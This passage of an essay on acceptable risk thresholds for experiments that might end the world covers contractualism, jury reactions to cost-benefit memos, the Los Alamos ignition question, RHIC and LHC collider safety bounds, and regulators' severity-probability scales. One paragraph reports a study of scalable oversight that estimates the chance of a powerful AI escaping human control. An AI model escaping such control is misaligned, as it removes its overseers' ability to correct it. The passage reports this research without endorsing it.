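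An insecticide injury is a poor guide to extinction. Viscusi suspected that some shoppers wondered what else might be wrong with a product that had become more dangerous. He would use the ordinary value of life unless someone could show that shoppers' stronger reaction to the added danger was rational. That is sensible for measuring people's losses, but respecting their consent means counting a refusal even when an economist thinks the reasons for it are bad.

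### Prospects and victims

Contractualism, a moral theory associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, offers a way to respect each person without asking everyone's permission. Under this theory, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Contractualists usually compare objections one person at a time instead of adding them up, but they disagree about how to do this when nobody knows who will be harmed.

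Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) defends *ex ante* contractualism, which judges each person's prospects beforehand. *Ex post* contractualists look at what happens to the eventual victims. Suppose a vaccine would spare a million children a painful week of illness but kill one of them, and nobody can predict which. Beforehand, each child would avoid a week of pain in return for a one in a million chance of death, which many parents would accept. Afterward, one child has died, which is far worse than the week of pain any other child was spared. An ex post contractualist would apparently have to reject the vaccine and most road traffic.

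The ex ante version has difficulty when we know who is in danger. Suppose we can either rescue one trapped miner or pay for a safety measure that would save about five people in a population of a million. The miner faces certain death, while each of the others faces only a 5 in 1 million chance of dying, so the miner has the strongest individual claim even though more people would die if we rescue him. Tomi Francis thought this gave identified people implausibly high priority, but he also rejected the ex post version for failing to respect the separateness of persons. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposed counting both the harms people eventually suffer and the risks they live under.

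The two versions give the same result when everyone would die together. The vaccine is very unlikely to kill any particular child but will kill somebody, whereas the laboratory run is as likely to kill somebody as it is to kill any particular person, at 1 in 100 million. An ex post contractualist who discounts a victim's objection by the chance that there will be any victims therefore reaches the same result as Frick's approach. One who doesn't discount it would have to reject the run, along with every other activity that could conceivably kill someone.

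The two versions of contractualism still differ on the factory's fumes, even though the fumes would expose each person to the same risk as the run, because an ex post contractualist knows that some people will almost certainly die. Zameska argued in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* that the standpoints of people we know to be actual take priority over standpoints that may turn out to belong to nobody. That seems to make the fumes harder to justify than the run.

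Contractualism therefore offers little protection against a small risk of extinction. As with the pairwise version of the Hand formula, a few investors who each stood to lose millions would have stronger objections than anyone who faced a 1 in 100 million chance of death. A contractualist could reply that investors have no claim to profits that depend on endangering others, but taxi drivers also earn money by endangering others. The reply therefore needs an account of which risks people may impose for profit, which contractualism was supposed to provide.

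### How jurors react to a written calculation

Experiments on jurors suggest that writing down the expected deaths and the benefits before approving the run could backfire on a careful director who hopes to show that the decision was responsible.

For *Corporate Risk Analysis*, published in 2000, Viscusi gave 489 people eligible for jury service a written case about a car with a dangerous electrical system. A safer design would have prevented ten deaths at a cost of $40 million, or $400 per car and $4 million per life saved. The company had not adopted it, and a court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. Participants decided whether to add punitive damages, which punish a defendant, and how much to award. Different groups read different accounts of what the company had done. A follow-up study with 206 people tested two more versions, shown in the last two rows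 of the table.

| What the company did | Favored punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No cost-benefit analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing each life at $800,000 | about the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing each life at $3 million, as the government's car safety agency then did | no lower | $10 million |
| A staff engineer's analysis, which the company never used | 89% | $3 million |
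| Analysis, with an explanation that similar studies had led to other safety improvements | 76% | $1 million |

Jurors gave the heaviest punishment to the company that placed the highest value on a life. Viscusi suspected that they treated the company's figure as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it to send a message.

Some of their hostility may have been reasonable. Economists then typically valued a life at about $7 million, so a company that refused to spend $4 million to save one was arguably too careless. But that criticism applies equally to the company that made no calculation, and it cannot explain why valuing a life at $3 million led to a larger award than valuing it at $800,000.

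The participants only read a short description and answered questions, without hearing lawyers or deliberating, but real juries have reacted similarly. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after a fuel fire severely burned six people. The plaintiffs used a 1973 memo in which an engineer had valued each death at $200,000 and calculated that preventing such fires was worth $2.20 per new car. Moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59. Viscusi calculated that at $7 million per life the benefit would have been about $77 per car, well above the cost of moving the tank. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun thought the experimental result was unsurprising after the public anger over Ford's similar analysis of the Pinto.

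Judges may be more receptive than jurors. According to Open Casebook's *Punitive Damages*, the jury in the Pinto case awarded one victim $125 million in punitive damages, which the court cut to $3.5 million after Ford moved for a new trial. Viscusi (2000) reported in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* that jurors made especially large errors when a harm was unlikely but very severe, and that state judges were less prone to mistaken beliefs about risk. An extinction risk is the most extreme case of an unlikely but severe harm.

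Nobody could award punitive damages after an extinction, but a jury considering an endangerment charge might read a director's memo with the same hostility. A memo that weighs 80 expected deaths against $10 billion may persuade jurors that the director was callous as well as aware of the danger. The experiments suggest that the memo should record what the analysis changed, such as a shield the laboratory bought or a more dangerous run it canceled. This evidence is modest because only about a hundred people read the version with the explanation, and three quarters of them still wanted to punish the company.

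Companies can respond by no longer writing such memos. Viscusi blamed earlier verdicts for the culture at General Motors before it recalled millions of cars with faulty ignition switches in 2014. A 315-page report the company commissioned mentioned no safety studies of the switch. It described the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan that nobody intended to carry out.

Viscusi proposed protecting companies that follow the government's method and use its value of life. If a company's analysis showed that a precaution was not worth its cost, the company could use the analysis in its defense, but plaintiffs could not use it against the company. A company that ignored an analysis that favored the precaution would get no protection. This is a reasonable rule for cars, where the government has an established method and plenty of data. But it would also protect a laboratory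 whose calculation counted only people alive today and accepted the 1 in 100 million figure without question. The run would pass the cost-benefit test, and a plaintiff could not use the calculation to show the jury that the director had expected 80 deaths.

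## The limits proposed for experiments that might end the world

A director deciding whether a 1 in 100 million risk of extinction is acceptable could look at the limits other scientists have proposed. Physicists have discussed the question since the 1940s without agreeing on an answer, and their proposed limits run from 3 in a million to less than 1 in 10^22 a year.

### Igniting the atmosphere

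During the Second World War, some of the physicists designing the atomic bomb worried that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, which might heat the surrounding air enough for more nuclei to fuse, until the reaction had spread around the world. The physicists also considered whether a similar reaction might spread through the oceans.

Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate who helped lead the bomb project, is supposed to have set a limit on this risk. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2002) traced the story to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. She reported that Compton had decided not to go ahead if the chance of a global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

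No such calculation seems to exist. At Los Alamos, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared the energy that fusion would add to hot air with the energy that the air would lose as radiation. They deliberately overestimated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei would fuse whenever they collided with enough energy. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, by a factor of at least 1.6. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but mentioned a remote chance that the air could burn in some more complicated way and recommended further work. They gave no probability, and Kent found nothing in their analysis from which to derive one.

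In 2000, Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, about the puzzle. Bethe replied through a colleague that the analysis was definitive. He saw no meaningful probability to calculate, because there was no plausible way to reach the conditions for a runaway reaction. He suggested that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far too large". Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets before the first test in July 1945 on whether it would wipe out life on Earth. According to Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Bethe said in a 1991 interview that physicists already knew by the time of the test that this was impossible.

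Kent still thought Compton had probably said it, because Compton apparently never corrected Buck's article. If he did say it, the figure suggests how much risk a senior scientist was willing to run, though it is useless as an estimate of the danger. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a 3 in a million chance of killing them all comes to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Compton could have thought this was justified for a weapon that might end a war in which tens of millions died. A peacetime laboratory has no comparable reason, so it could not easily rely on his limit, even though the risk from one run is 300 times smaller.

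*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students, examines how reliably weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. It defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that a powerful AI will escape human control. Tegmark calculated this probability at 90 percent, and he wants every company building superintelligent AI to calculate it too. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said, as quoted in PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*.

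Tegmark and his students called the Compton story apocryphal and gave Compton's limit as 3 in 100,000, ten times Buck's figure. PC Gamer gave it as 1 in 3 million, a ninth of Buck's figure. No one seems to have had to use the limit.

Calculating the constant would be useful, but a company that got 5 percent would still need a limit to compare it with. The calculation would also be much less reliable than the one at Los Alamos, which was based on well-established physics.

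### The strangelet scare

The collider that Posner thought might not be worth building was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island. It smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. In July 1999, shortly before its planned start, *Scientific American* printed a reader's letter about whether the collider could create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but he raised another possibility, the strangelet. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter made partly of strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei do not contain.

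Wilczek called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but the press took up the story anyway, as *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) recounts. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to report on the danger. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) says that advances in string theory later undermined the reasons Wilczek's reply to the letter had given for ruling out black holes.

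A strangelet would be dangerous only if it had a negative electric charge and lasted long enough to come to rest in ordinary matter. It would then attract and absorb one positively charged nucleus after another, growing each time. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, calculated that if it consumed the whole Earth, it would leave a ball about 100 meters in radius.

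In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the Brookhaven panel (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999) argued that every step was unlikely: small strangelets would probably fall apart, the collider was a poor place to make them, and they would almost certainly have a positive charge, which would make them harmless. The panel did not want to rely on theory alone, so it also considered evidence from the Moon.

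Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have bombarded the Moon for billions of years. The panel estimated that iron nuclei have struck iron on the Moon's surface about 10^28 times, whereas RHIC would produce about 200 billion collisions in ten years. If such collisions created dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have turned into strange matter long ago.

One weakness of the comparison is that a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so any strangelet it made would probably fly off at high speed and break up. At RHIC two beams meet head-on, and a strangelet might emerge slowly enough to survive. Dar and colleagues at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide head-on with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up in newly forming stars and eventually make them explode. Astronomers see only a few exploding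 stars per galaxy every thousand years, so the chance of a dangerous strangelet must be below 1 in 10^19 per collision. For RHIC's 200 billion collisions over ten years, the total chance is then below 2 in 100 million.

### A comfortable margin of error

In the first version of their report, Busza and colleagues calculated that if RHIC were going to make one strangelet, about 10,000 would have survived on the Moon under one set of assumptions and about 50,000 under another. They wrote that these figures left "a comfortable margin of error". But if 10,000 strangelets on the Moon correspond to one at RHIC, the Moon's survival shows only that RHIC's chance of making one is below about 1 in 10,000. Kent put this bound at 1 in 5,000 and remarked that no sane person would try to reassure the public with it.

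Dar and colleagues also misdescribed their result, concluding that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their upper bound on the risk is equivalent to 2 in 1 billion per year. If the true risk were that high, the collider would produce an average of one dangerous strangelet in 500 million years, with about a 63 percent chance of at least one.

After Kent complained, Busza and colleagues recalculated their bounds and removed the reassuring language. They wrote that they would not try to decide what upper limit was acceptable. They still thought that theory showed RHIC was safe, but they conceded that observation alone could not provide a wholly satisfactory bound. The table shows the revised bounds and the expected deaths if the risk equaled each bound, assuming a population of 6 billion.

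| Basis of the bound | Bound over ten years | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Busza and colleagues: the Moon, iron nuclei at lower energy | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Dar and colleagues: stars that explode quickly | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Busza and colleagues: the Moon, heavier nuclei at lower energy | 2 in 1 million | 12,000 |
| Dar and colleagues: stars that are consumed slowly | 2 in 1 million | 12,000 |
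| Busza and colleagues: the Moon, iron nuclei at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Busza and colleagues: the Moon, heavier nuclei at RHIC's energy | no useful bound | no useful bound |

As Kent understood it, the U.S. government had authorized the experiments based on the original report, and nobody asked it to reconsider after the revision. In October 2002, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original. An official who had read only that version could honestly have believed that the margin was comfortable, but could not have been so sure after reading the revision as well.

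### Why Kent multiplied

Kent mainly objected to the claim that a bound of 2 in 100 million was reassuring by itself. With 6 billion people alive, that bound allowed for 120 expected deaths. He thought that RHIC would never have received permission if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and guessed that most people would tolerate no more than about ten deaths. He would call the risk negligible only if expected deaths were well below one, which means a probability far smaller than 1 in 6 billion.

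Álvaro De Rújula, who led the CERN team, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Even at the bound, each person's risk would be small, similar to a typical American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year, but the disaster would kill everyone at once.

Kent defended the multiplication by appealing to risk aversion. Investors usually demand higher expected profits from riskier investments, and people buy insurance even though the odds favor the insurer. By the same principle, a small chance of killing 6 billion people should be at least as bad as the certainty of killing 120.

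A principle about money may not apply to deaths. People insure their houses because losing everything would hurt them far more than paying the premiums, but a person's death is no less bad when fewer others die. Some people would also find 120 certain deaths harder to justify than a gamble that will almost surely hurt nobody. Still, extinction would destroy everything the dead might have left behind, which is a good reason not to treat the gamble as *better* than 120 separate deaths.

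Kent's comparison is stricter than the Hand formula, which a run passes if only people now alive are counted. Kent would ask whether anyone would approve a run that was certain to kill 80 members of the public. It is hard to imagine a government doing so. Governments do approve highways that will kill more people, but most of those victims chose to use the roads.

### Treating a bound as the true risk

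The figure of 120 deaths on average from RHIC came from a risk bound, which is an upper limit on a probability. The true risk could be anywhere below that limit, and Kent did not think RHIC would kill that many people on average. He wrote that the true risk was precisely zero if current theory was right.

Suppose a manufacturer tests 1,000 parachutes and all of them open. It can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000, but the true rate might be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. If another 9,000 open, the upper bound falls to about 3 in 10,000, though the parachutes are no safer than before.

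Both teams had suggested that the evidence from the Moon and stars was enough by itself, so that nobody needed to decide how far to trust the theory. Kent tested this claim by asking whether we would go ahead if we *knew* that the risk was as high as the bound allowed. If we would not, the bound alone does not make the experiment acceptable.

This is a sensible test when an error could kill everyone. A bound might still form part of a good case for safety if the theory were convincing too. But the two kinds of argument overlap, because physicists need theory to derive the bounds. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found several ways in which the evidence could mislead. In their revised report, Busza and colleagues described a case in which a strangelet lasts long enough to start growing on Earth but decays in space before a star can form. In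 that case, exploding stars would provide no evidence about the danger at RHIC.

Recklessness depends on what a person believed about the risk, so an upper bound on that risk is poor evidence of recklessness. If the laboratories' figure of 1 in 100 million were only an upper bound, a director could accept it and still believe that the true risk was zero. That defense would be much weaker if the director knew they had no theory or other evidence to support that belief.

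### From nuclear waste to extinction

Kent next asked what limit would be consistent with existing safety policy. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board had set rules for sites that store solid nuclear waste. For the people most exposed, the risk of serious harm had to be below 1 in 100,000 a year, and operators had to keep trying to reduce it until it was below 1 in 1 million. The board set a separate limit of 1 in 1 million a year for unlikely natural events, such as an earthquake, that could cause serious harm. Kent estimated that a typical event covered by these rules would kill about five people.

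Killing 6 billion people is 1.2 billion times worse than killing five. If the acceptable probability falls in strict proportion, 1 in 1 million a year becomes about 1 in 10^15 a year. The better of the two bounds from Dar and colleagues, 2 in 1 billion a year, was 2 million times too high by that standard. Kent concluded that an acceptable risk of extinction would have to be much smaller than even 1 in 10^15 a year.

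He then added future generations. If 10 billion people are alive at any time, each lives for 100 years, and humanity lasts for the billion years the Earth has left, about 10^17 people have yet to live. That is 10 million times the present population, so the limit falls to 1 in 10^22 a year. Kent thought this was controversial but pointed out that the board's guidelines protected future people at least as much as people alive now.

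The guidelines give Kent less support than they seem to. A rule that protects people in the year 3000 from buried waste assumes that those people will exist. It does not imply that we would wrong anyone by preventing them from being born. Kent made a better argument when he asked whether it would be far worse to kill everyone than to kill almost everyone and leave the planet habitable. The number of immediate deaths is nearly the same, so anyone who answers yes must care a great deal about what comes afterward.

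The smaller step, from nuclear waste to the lives of people now alive, is also open to doubt. Kent took a limit set for a handful of deaths and lowered it in strict proportion to cover billions. The board had not said that its limit should keep falling in this way, and neither had the judges in *Hall* or *Mabior*.

### Benefits, strictness and other values

Critics objected that Kent's limits ignored the benefits of the experiments. He answered that the comparison with 120 certain deaths already took the benefits into account, because people would refuse to trade that many lives for what RHIC might discover. He conceded that the limit of 1 in 10^15 might be too strict once the benefits were considered. But physicists would then have to argue that the benefits justified the risk, and they had instead told the public that the risk was negligible.

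His concession matters more than he suggested. At $10 million per life, a 1 in 10^15 annual chance of killing 6 billion people is an expected loss of $60 a year. It would be odd to cancel an experiment worth billions of dollars to avoid that. The nuclear waste rule is just as strict, since a 1 in 1 million chance of killing five people is an expected loss of $50 a year, but a waste site can often meet the rule by adding another barrier. A physicist whose experiment cannot meet its limit may have to wait or give up. The 1 in 10^15 limit looks far less strict if future lives count, because the expected loss is then 100 lives a year, or $1 billion.

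Another complaint was that such limits would stop many ordinary activities, not just colliders. Kent thought it too early to worry about this, since nobody had identified which activities would have to stop. He believed further theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could have made RHIC's bounds much tighter. If a limit proved impossible to apply consistently, people could reconsider it.

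This answer is reasonable for RHIC but too optimistic about the smallest probabilities, because the safety argument might be wrong. If the argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 1 in 10^12 to keep the total below 1 in 10^15. It is hard to see what evidence could establish that. A limit that no experiment could be shown to meet would in practice ban every experiment for which someone had proposed a way it could end the world.

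Some people told Kent that survival is not all that matters. They argued that individuals shorten their lives with risky pleasures, and that perhaps humanity should also accept some danger for a better existence. Kent found this arguable, but saw no consensus on what should replace lives as the measure. A mountaineer also risks mainly their own life, while a laboratory would be choosing for everyone else.

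### The asteroid test

Officials at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a more lenient standard, the "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid. An asteroid 10 kilometers wide hits the Earth about once every 100 million years, and could well wipe out humanity. Kent put the resulting risk of extinction at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 1 billion a year. A more cautious version of the test requires the artificial risk to be very much smaller than the natural one.

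The test appeals to many people, perhaps because a risk that is small compared with one we already live with would hardly change humanity's prospects. Kent found that other equally thoughtful people considered it irrational, and he agreed with them. Nearly everyone alive today will die within 120 years anyway, but an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse itself by saying that those deaths were few compared with the natural ones. He also pointed out that the risk from asteroids is not fixed, since people can look for ways to deflect them.

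His objection is convincing against the claim that the test makes a risk *permissible*, because a natural danger is no reason to create another. The comparison is more useful for deciding where to spend money on safety, because it makes little sense to spend heavily on a tiny artificial risk while ignoring a larger natural one that would be cheaper to reduce.

The next table applies all these limits to one laboratory's run, assuming one run a year. It uses the stricter figure for asteroids and bases the limit of one expected death on today's population of 8 billion.

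| Proposed limit | Highest acceptable risk | A run with a 1 in 100 million risk |
|---|---|---|
| Compton's reported limit | 3 in 1 million | 300 times below the limit |
| Asteroid test | 1 in 1 billion a year | 10 times above |
| One expected death | 1 in 8 billion | 80 times above |
| Consistency with nuclear waste rules | 1 in 10^15 a year | 10 million times above |
| The same, counting future lives | 1 in 10^22 a year | 100 trillion times above |

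The run meets only the limit that Compton is said to have set in wartime, and it would do so even at the corrected risk of 1 in 990,000. With the higher estimate for asteroids, it would be exactly at the limit of the asteroid test.

### The Large Hadron Collider

Kent wanted people to agree on a limit for acceptable risk before anyone proposed a dangerous experiment, and wanted experts with no stake in the result to judge whether the experiment stayed within that limit. CERN met neither condition when it prepared to start the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2008. Its management had commissioned a safety report from outside experts in 2003, but had five physicists in its own theory division update it.

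The argument from exploding stars gives a much weaker bound for the LHC. Dar and colleagues warned in 1999 that their safety margin would be about 53,000 times smaller for collisions between lead nuclei there, because cosmic rays with enough energy are much rarer. That raises the bound from 2 in 100 million to about 1 in 1,000 over ten years.

The new review relied partly on results from RHIC. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) reported in *Bewertung der Sicherheit von Teilchenkollisionen am LHC*, the German edition of the review, that the particles produced at RHIC fitted a simple thermodynamic model. According to that model, strangelets, if they exist at all, should be produced even less often at the LHC than at RHIC.

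For other dangers, the review compared the LHC's proton collisions with cosmic rays. By its estimate, the LHC would produce about 10^17 collisions in each of its two main detectors over its lifetime. More than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least as much collision energy have hit the Earth since it formed, the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programs. The Sun, which has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, has been exposed to the equivalent of about a billion. Ellis and colleagues estimated that cosmic rays hitting all the stars in the visible universe have repeated the LHC's program about 10^31 times, with no sign of a disaster.

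If we treat these figures as bounds, the Earth's survival shows only that the risk is below roughly 1 in 100,000, which is weaker than Compton's limit. The figure for the whole universe gives a bound of about 1 in 10^31, far below even Kent's strictest limit. But that bound is only as reliable as the assumptions that those distant collisions were similar to the LHC's and that we would have noticed the damage.

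Ellis and colleagues recognized that new particles made by cosmic rays would usually move fast, while those made at the LHC could be slow. A microscopic black hole made by a cosmic ray might therefore pass straight through the Earth. They expected any such black hole to decay almost at once. If it did not, they argued, cosmic rays would have left similar black holes trapped inside the Earth or other astronomical bodies, which have survived. They found no basis for any conceivable threat from the LHC.

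They did not say what probability of disaster would have been acceptable. This is understandable, since they thought there was no danger at all, but it left the collider's opponents, some of whom went to court, with no agreed limit against which to check the evidence. The twenty laboratories would be in a worse position if their experiment created conditions that do not occur in nature, because they also could not point to billions of years of harmless collisions.

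## How safety regulators trade severity against probability

Regulators who license aircraft, reactors and chemical plants have to decide what risk is acceptable, a question CERN left open, because they must either approve or refuse them. Several have set numerical scales on which the acceptable probability falls as the severity of the harm rises.

### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, classifies equipment failures by how severe their effects would be. Its guidance for large airplanes, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives the highest acceptable average rate for each class.

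| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | about 1 in 1 billion |

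Binding rules contain the same idea as this non-binding guidance. For smaller airplanes, the FAA's *Equipment, systems, and installations* (2016) requires a "logical and acceptable inverse relationship" between the probability of a failure and its severity. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the limit for catastrophic failures by dividing a target of one accident in 10 million hours among an assumed 100 possible failures.

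The scale stops at two deaths, so a failure that would kill two people has the same limit, 1 in 1 billion, as one that would kill 500. An airplane accident can kill only a limited number of people, so the FAA had no reason to add a row for higher death tolls. The scale is therefore not evidence that the permitted probability should stop falling at that limit.

If we treat one laboratory run as one flight hour, its 1 in 100 million risk of killing everyone is ten times the limit for a failure that might kill two people. But an airplane that flies 3,000 hours a year could have a 3 in 1 million chance of a particular catastrophic failure each year and still meet the limit. That is 300 times the risk from one run a year. The comparison therefore depends on the unit of exposure, and an experiment has no obvious one. Expected deaths are easier to compare. If the failure would kill all 200 people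 on board, the airplane's risk amounts to 0.0006 expected deaths a year, compared with 80 for the run.

In addition to using these rates, the FAA tells designers in its guidance to assume that any single part can fail, however unlikely that is, and to make sure that no such failure is catastrophic. It also warns that a calculation alone generally cannot show that a failure is extremely improbable, since the analysis is uncertain. This approach guards against flawed safety arguments, because a backup system can still save the airplane if someone has underestimated the chance that the main system fails. The laboratory's director should likewise be able to name something that would stop the accident if the 1 in 100 million figure were wrong.

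### Reactors

The best-known American limits for nuclear reactors are a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of severe core damage and a 1 in 1 million chance per year of a large release of radioactive material. The limit for a release is lower because a release can harm the public, and a core can melt without a large release if the containment building holds.

Both figures have a weaker legal status than their fame suggests. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recounts that the commission adopted the core-melt figure for a trial period in 1983 and left it out of the final policy in 1986. The final policy mentioned the large-release figure only as a guideline for the staff to examine. The NRC nevertheless came to use 1 in 10,000 as a subsidiary goal. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, gives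 the American objective for large releases early in an accident as 1 in 100,000 a year. The regulation itself requires only an "extremely low probability" of accidents that could release significant amounts of radioactive material, according to NRC guidance.

The numerical goals the commission did adopt in 1986 concern people who live near a reactor. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to their risk of sudden death from other accidents, and running the reactor should add no more than 0.1 percent to their risk of dying of cancer. If other accidents kill 1 in 2,000 people each year, reactor accidents may add an annual risk of 1 in 2 million. A laboratory run that exposes each person to a risk of only 1 in 100 million would easily meet that goal. Because the goal limits each person's risk, it does not become stricter when more people would die together.

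In 1980 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had proposed a stricter standard for accidents that killed many people soon afterward. It wanted to limit total deaths, with the number of early deaths raised to the power of 1.2 to give them extra weight. An accident with 1,000 early deaths would count as about 4,000, and one with 8 billion as about 770 billion. The commission's final goals did not include this weighting.

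Another early proposal, from the reactor company General Atomic, shows how much harder it is to agree on limits for deaths than for financial losses. For property damage, the company's engineers lowered the permitted probability in proportion to the loss, which they considered appropriate for commercial practice. For deaths, they offered two policies. At a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year, one allowed 100 eventual cancer deaths and the other 0.1.

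The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed U.S. rule that follows a May 2025 executive order, would sort possible accidents by new thresholds so that safety assessments focus on "credible, realistic risks". Depending on where the NRC sets those thresholds, the least likely accidents could receive less scrutiny even if they would do the most harm.

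### Curves for accidents that kill many people

A regulator can draw a curve instead of using a few classes. In 1967 the British nuclear official F. R. Farmer proposed one that set the permitted frequency of a reactor accident according to the amount of radioactive iodine it would release. Later regulators measured severity by deaths instead of iodine. The usual version, called an F-N curve, shows the highest permitted frequency (F) of accidents that kill N or more people.

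Britain's Health and Safety Executive set one point on such a curve in 2001. It regarded the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the probability is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure came from a study of the risks that society had been prepared to tolerate from the industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Analysts usually extend it in strict proportion, so that ten times as many deaths require a tenth of the probability:

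F = 0.01 / N

The Dutch criterion for hazardous sites falls with the square of the number of deaths, so that ten times as many deaths require a hundredth of the probability:

F = 0.001 / N²

The table compares the two and extends both to the whole population of the world.

| Deaths | British limit per year | Dutch limit per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
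| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 8 billion | about 1 in 10^12 | about 1 in 10^23 |

The Dutch limit is 100 times stricter than the British one at ten deaths and about 80 billion times stricter at 8 billion deaths. The risk from one laboratory run a year would exceed the British limit by a factor of 8,000 and the Dutch limit by a factor of about 640 trillion. Although the Dutch limit counts only people alive now, it is stricter than the limit Kent derived from radiation rules by counting future generations.

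On the British line, the number of deaths multiplied by the permitted probability is always 0.01 a year, so expected deaths count the same whether people die together or separately. The Dutch line permits fewer expected deaths as accidents get larger, on the view that one accident with 100 deaths is worse than 100 accidents with one death each. That view is reasonable because a large accident can overwhelm hospitals, destroy a whole community and make people lose trust in an industry. But following the Dutch line also means accepting more deaths overall if they happen in small accidents.

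Both criteria apply to industrial sites, where even a terrible accident would kill thousands of people at most, and neither was meant for extinction. The Health and Safety Executive warned that its figure might not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. The regulator chose only one point on the British line, at 50 deaths. Extending the line to 8 billion deaths means applying it to a death toll 160 million times larger.

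A smooth curve may also be the wrong shape. The reasons for giving extra weight to large accidents mostly concern effects on survivors, and extinction leaves none. The loss of future generations also occurs almost entirely when too few people are left for humanity to recover, rather than building up gradually as deaths rise.

Like Kent's limits, the extended criteria are hard to defend for valuable work. If each life is valued at $10 million, the expected loss is $100,000 a year for a risk exactly at the British limit and about a ten-thousandth of a cent a year for one at the Dutch limit. Even for industrial sites, regulators don't rely on these limits alone. Dutch authorities may approve a site that exceeds their limit if they explain why, and British operators below the limit must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

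### Lead and benzene

American courts have had to decide how far an agency may use a sliding scale when a statute gives no numbers. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), manufacturers challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) plan to reduce the lead in gasoline. The Clean Air Act let the agency control fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare", and the manufacturers argued that the EPA first had to prove actual harm.

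The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the plan by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that danger depends on both probability and severity, so it has no fixed minimum probability. An agency could therefore find endangerment in "a lesser risk of a greater harm" or a greater risk of a lesser one. Congress largely endorsed this approach in 1977 by amending the act to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" people.

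*Ethyl* states the modest claim about the sliding scale as clearly as any American decision, but a footnote limits it. Wright wrote there that the principle had to stay within reasonable bounds, and he cited a decision by the same court from the year before. That decision had let the government give the worst kind of reactor accident only minimal consideration in an environmental review because it was so improbable. Also, millions of people in *Ethyl* were breathing lead every day, so the dispute was about how much it harmed them rather than about a tiny chance of disaster.

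In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case, the Supreme Court set aside a workplace limit on benzene, a chemical that causes leukemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had lowered the permitted level from 10 parts per million to 1 without showing that workers faced a significant risk at the higher level. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for a plurality that the agency had to find a "significant" risk before it could act.

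Stevens wrote that a one in a billion chance of getting a fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be a significant risk. He thought a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant if regularly breathing gasoline vapor had a one in a thousand chance of being fatal. He left the agency to judge the risks in between and said that it did not have to calculate an exact probability.

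The risks in the examples are closer than they look. Someone who had eight such drinks a day for 70 years would have about 200,000, with a total risk of about 1 in 5,000. As with flight hours, a risk can seem negligible or serious depending on how much exposure one counts.

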